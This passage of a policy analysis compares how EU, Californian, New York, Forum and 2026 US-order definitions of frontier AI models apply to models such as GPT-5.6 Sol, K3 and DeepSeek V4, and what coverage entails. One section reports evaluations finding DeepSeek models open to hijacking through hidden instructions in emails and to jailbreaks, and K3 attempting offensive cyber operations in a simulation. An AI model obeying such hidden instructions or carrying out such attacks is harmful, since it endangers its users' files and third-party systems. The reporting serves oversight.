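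| o4-mini, 2025 | Probably out | Probably in | Probably out | Probably out | Depends on its teacher | Probably out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | In | In | Probably in | Unknown | Unknown | Probably in |

GPT-4 no longer meets the two relative definitions because newer models are better, assuming that "today" in the British wording means the day someone applies it. It still exceeds the European threshold.

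Grok 3 meets all the compute and cost conditions. At Clark's 2024 price of $69 million for 10^26 operations, its training cost more than $300 million, three times the minimum in the first RAISE Act.

The entries for the 2026 order are the least certain, because they depend on leaks about an unpublished document. The order's text mentions only hacking ability. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), the framework that followed defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. One source told Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean".

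GPT-4 and Grok 3 were closed and among the best models of their day, but they were probably not good enough at hacking to qualify. The government intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Mythos is an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, which it does far better than GPT-4 or Grok 3 could.

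GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify under the compute rules. An outside estimate puts the earlier GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so Sol could be on either side of the American threshold. OpenAI publishes a framework to comply with California's law, which suggests that it considers itself a frontier developer but doesn't show which of its models make it one. Stronger models have come out since Sol, so it too will drop out of the relative definitions.

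EU law and the British paper classify Veo 3 differently. The European Commission's guidelines count a model that generates video from text as general-purpose if training it took enough compute, while the British paper gives an image generator as an example of a narrow system. In California, a lawyer could also argue that a model that only makes videos is not designed for general output.

OpenAI released o4-mini alongside the larger and stronger o3, so o4-mini probably did not match the most advanced models. It outperformed year-old models in mathematics and programming, but small models tend to know fewer facts, and the Forum's rule doesn't specify how to weigh those skills against factual knowledge. Under the first RAISE Act, its status would depend on whether OpenAI had distilled it from a model above the thresholds, and that information is not public. The same question could arise for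 a Chinese model trained on an American model's answers.

### Open-weight models from China

The relative definitions disagree about K3 because they allow different gaps between a model and the best one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 would qualify if "match" means matching one of the leading models, but not if it is compared with Fable 5 alone.

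The Forum's rule is much easier to apply here, because it allows a model to be up to a year behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four months since January 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured V4 Pro specifically as about eight months behind the leading American models. Both gaps are under a year, so the strongest Chinese models qualify.

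Before any reinforcement learning, V4 Pro is 3 × 10^23 operations short of the European threshold of 10^25. At about 8 operations per active parameter for each token the model writes and learns from, about 760 billion tokens would bring it to the threshold. That is half the reinforcement learning programme in the earlier invented example, so V4 Pro may well have passed 10^25. But the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report a total above or below the threshold.

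K3's technical report gives it about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, according to genaiassembling. If that figure holds, K3 at 2 × 10^25 operations is roughly equivalent to what K2's methods would have produced with 5 × 10^25, even though the two would be different sizes when measured by operations.

### DeepSeek's weak safeguards

California's threshold excludes all of DeepSeek's models discussed here. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted this in October 2025, and that CAISI had found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hijacking means taking over an AI agent with instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email. Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. NIST's published summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, says these weaknesses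 may endanger developers, consumers and national security.

This is evidence against using compute alone to decide which models are safe, but a better measure of ability would not have solved the problem. CAISI also found that the models performed worse than American ones, so a definition based on leading capabilities might have excluded them too. None of the six definitions considers how well a model's safeguards work. European law comes closest, but only in that it does not let developers use good safeguards as a reason for exemption.

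The danger of weak safeguards depends partly on the model's abilities. A jailbreak does little harm if the model can't provide dangerous information, but a hijacked agent can leak its user's files even if the model is mediocre. Someone planning an attack might also get more help from a model that is eight months behind and answers everything than from a leading model that refuses.

In a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, NIST (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. K3 completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The simulation was easier to attack than a real network because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built in for the attacker. In an August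 letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quoted the assessors' finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Lowering California's threshold to 3 × 10^24 operations would bring in DeepSeek-V3, R1 and many other models. This would achieve little by itself, because unless DeepSeek's annual revenue exceeded $500 million, its main new duty at release would be a short transparency report. A law that required developers to test safeguards would address CAISI's findings more directly.

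### What being covered brings

The definitions also have different consequences for developers whose models meet them. Brookings gives the deadlines for SB 53 and the fines under the first RAISE Act.

| Instrument | What a covered developer must do or may receive | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nothing specific. Companies that signed the later Seoul commitments promised a published safety framework | None |
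| Frontier Model Forum | May apply for membership, then shares safety information and pays towards the Forum for at least three years | None |
| EU presumption | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Publish a report at release and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Large developers also publish a safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
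| RAISE Act as first passed, for large developers | Annual audits, and no release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| 2026 order | May give the government up to 30 days of access and choose early customers with it | None |

The 2026 order has no penalties, yet it delayed a product more visibly than any of the laws. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it. OpenAI then released a preview to a limited group, which Fortune (2026) linked to the order. Axios published its report on June 25, the same date as the earliest of the government messages about trusted partners that officials later withheld from Protect Democracy. Those messages were therefore probably about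 GPT-5.6, but confirming this would require the withheld records.

Under its own rules, OpenAI placed Sol below the Critical level for hacking because, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government and OpenAI both used absolute thresholds for the same skill, but the government's was apparently lower or measured something different.

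The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". The order explicitly says the opposite, and OpenAI had been working with officials on its own initiative. But Axios also reported that Anthropic had revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a Commerce Department directive. A company that had just seen that happen to a competitor would have had good reason to agree to a request, whatever the order said about licensing.

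During the government's review, employees of companies that join the process would have limited access to the model, and the companies would have to keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it, according to Axios. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing later makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix anything.

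As of September, the framework had no guidelines for reporting incidents publicly, Axios found, whereas the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A model can therefore go through the strictest review before release in the United States, and its developer can still have no federal duty under the framework to report incidents afterwards. California's rules fill part of that gap for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

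### Who gained and who escaped

Grok 3 would have been the first model known to exceed the general threshold in President Biden's interim rule, but President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, weeks before xAI released the model. xAI might have had to report the training run while it was in progress. The rescission also removed the only threshold that xTrimoPGLM-100B clearly passed. Trump's own order, 17 months later, focused on hacking, so it brought back some scrutiny of leading chatbots but none of protein models.

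Changes to the state bills mostly eased requirements on large companies' smaller models and on mid-sized companies. If SB 53 had kept its July 2025 scope, it could have covered o4-mini, provided OpenAI had also trained a model above the threshold. Frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million would also have had to publish safety frameworks. New York's removal of its cost condition did not clearly bring any model in the table into scope, but it will matter more as training gets cheaper.

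The Frontier Model Forum moved in the other direction. Read strictly, its founding wording covered no released model. Under its present rule, R1, V4 Pro and K3 make their developers eligible for membership, provided the developers also meet the Forum's other conditions. None of these developers has a seat on its board.

The exclusion of open-weight models from the 2026 framework may matter most for American developers. Reviewing a model before release is especially useful if its weights are about to become public, because nobody can recall them afterward. Exempt developers avoid delays, but smaller and open-source laboratories told Fortune (2026) that they feared the framework would entrench closed models that customers regard as government-approved. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies about considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

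An extension would probably not reach Moonshot or DeepSeek. The framework relies on companies that want to be on good terms with the US government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". But the government can examine Chinese open-weight models without their developers' help, because anyone can download them. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The American and British institutes published their assessment of K3 in July, days after the model's launch. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI was no longer publishing some of its results. Whether the public learns about the risks of a Chinese model therefore depends less on whether the model meets any definition than on whether officials choose to test it and publish what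 they find.
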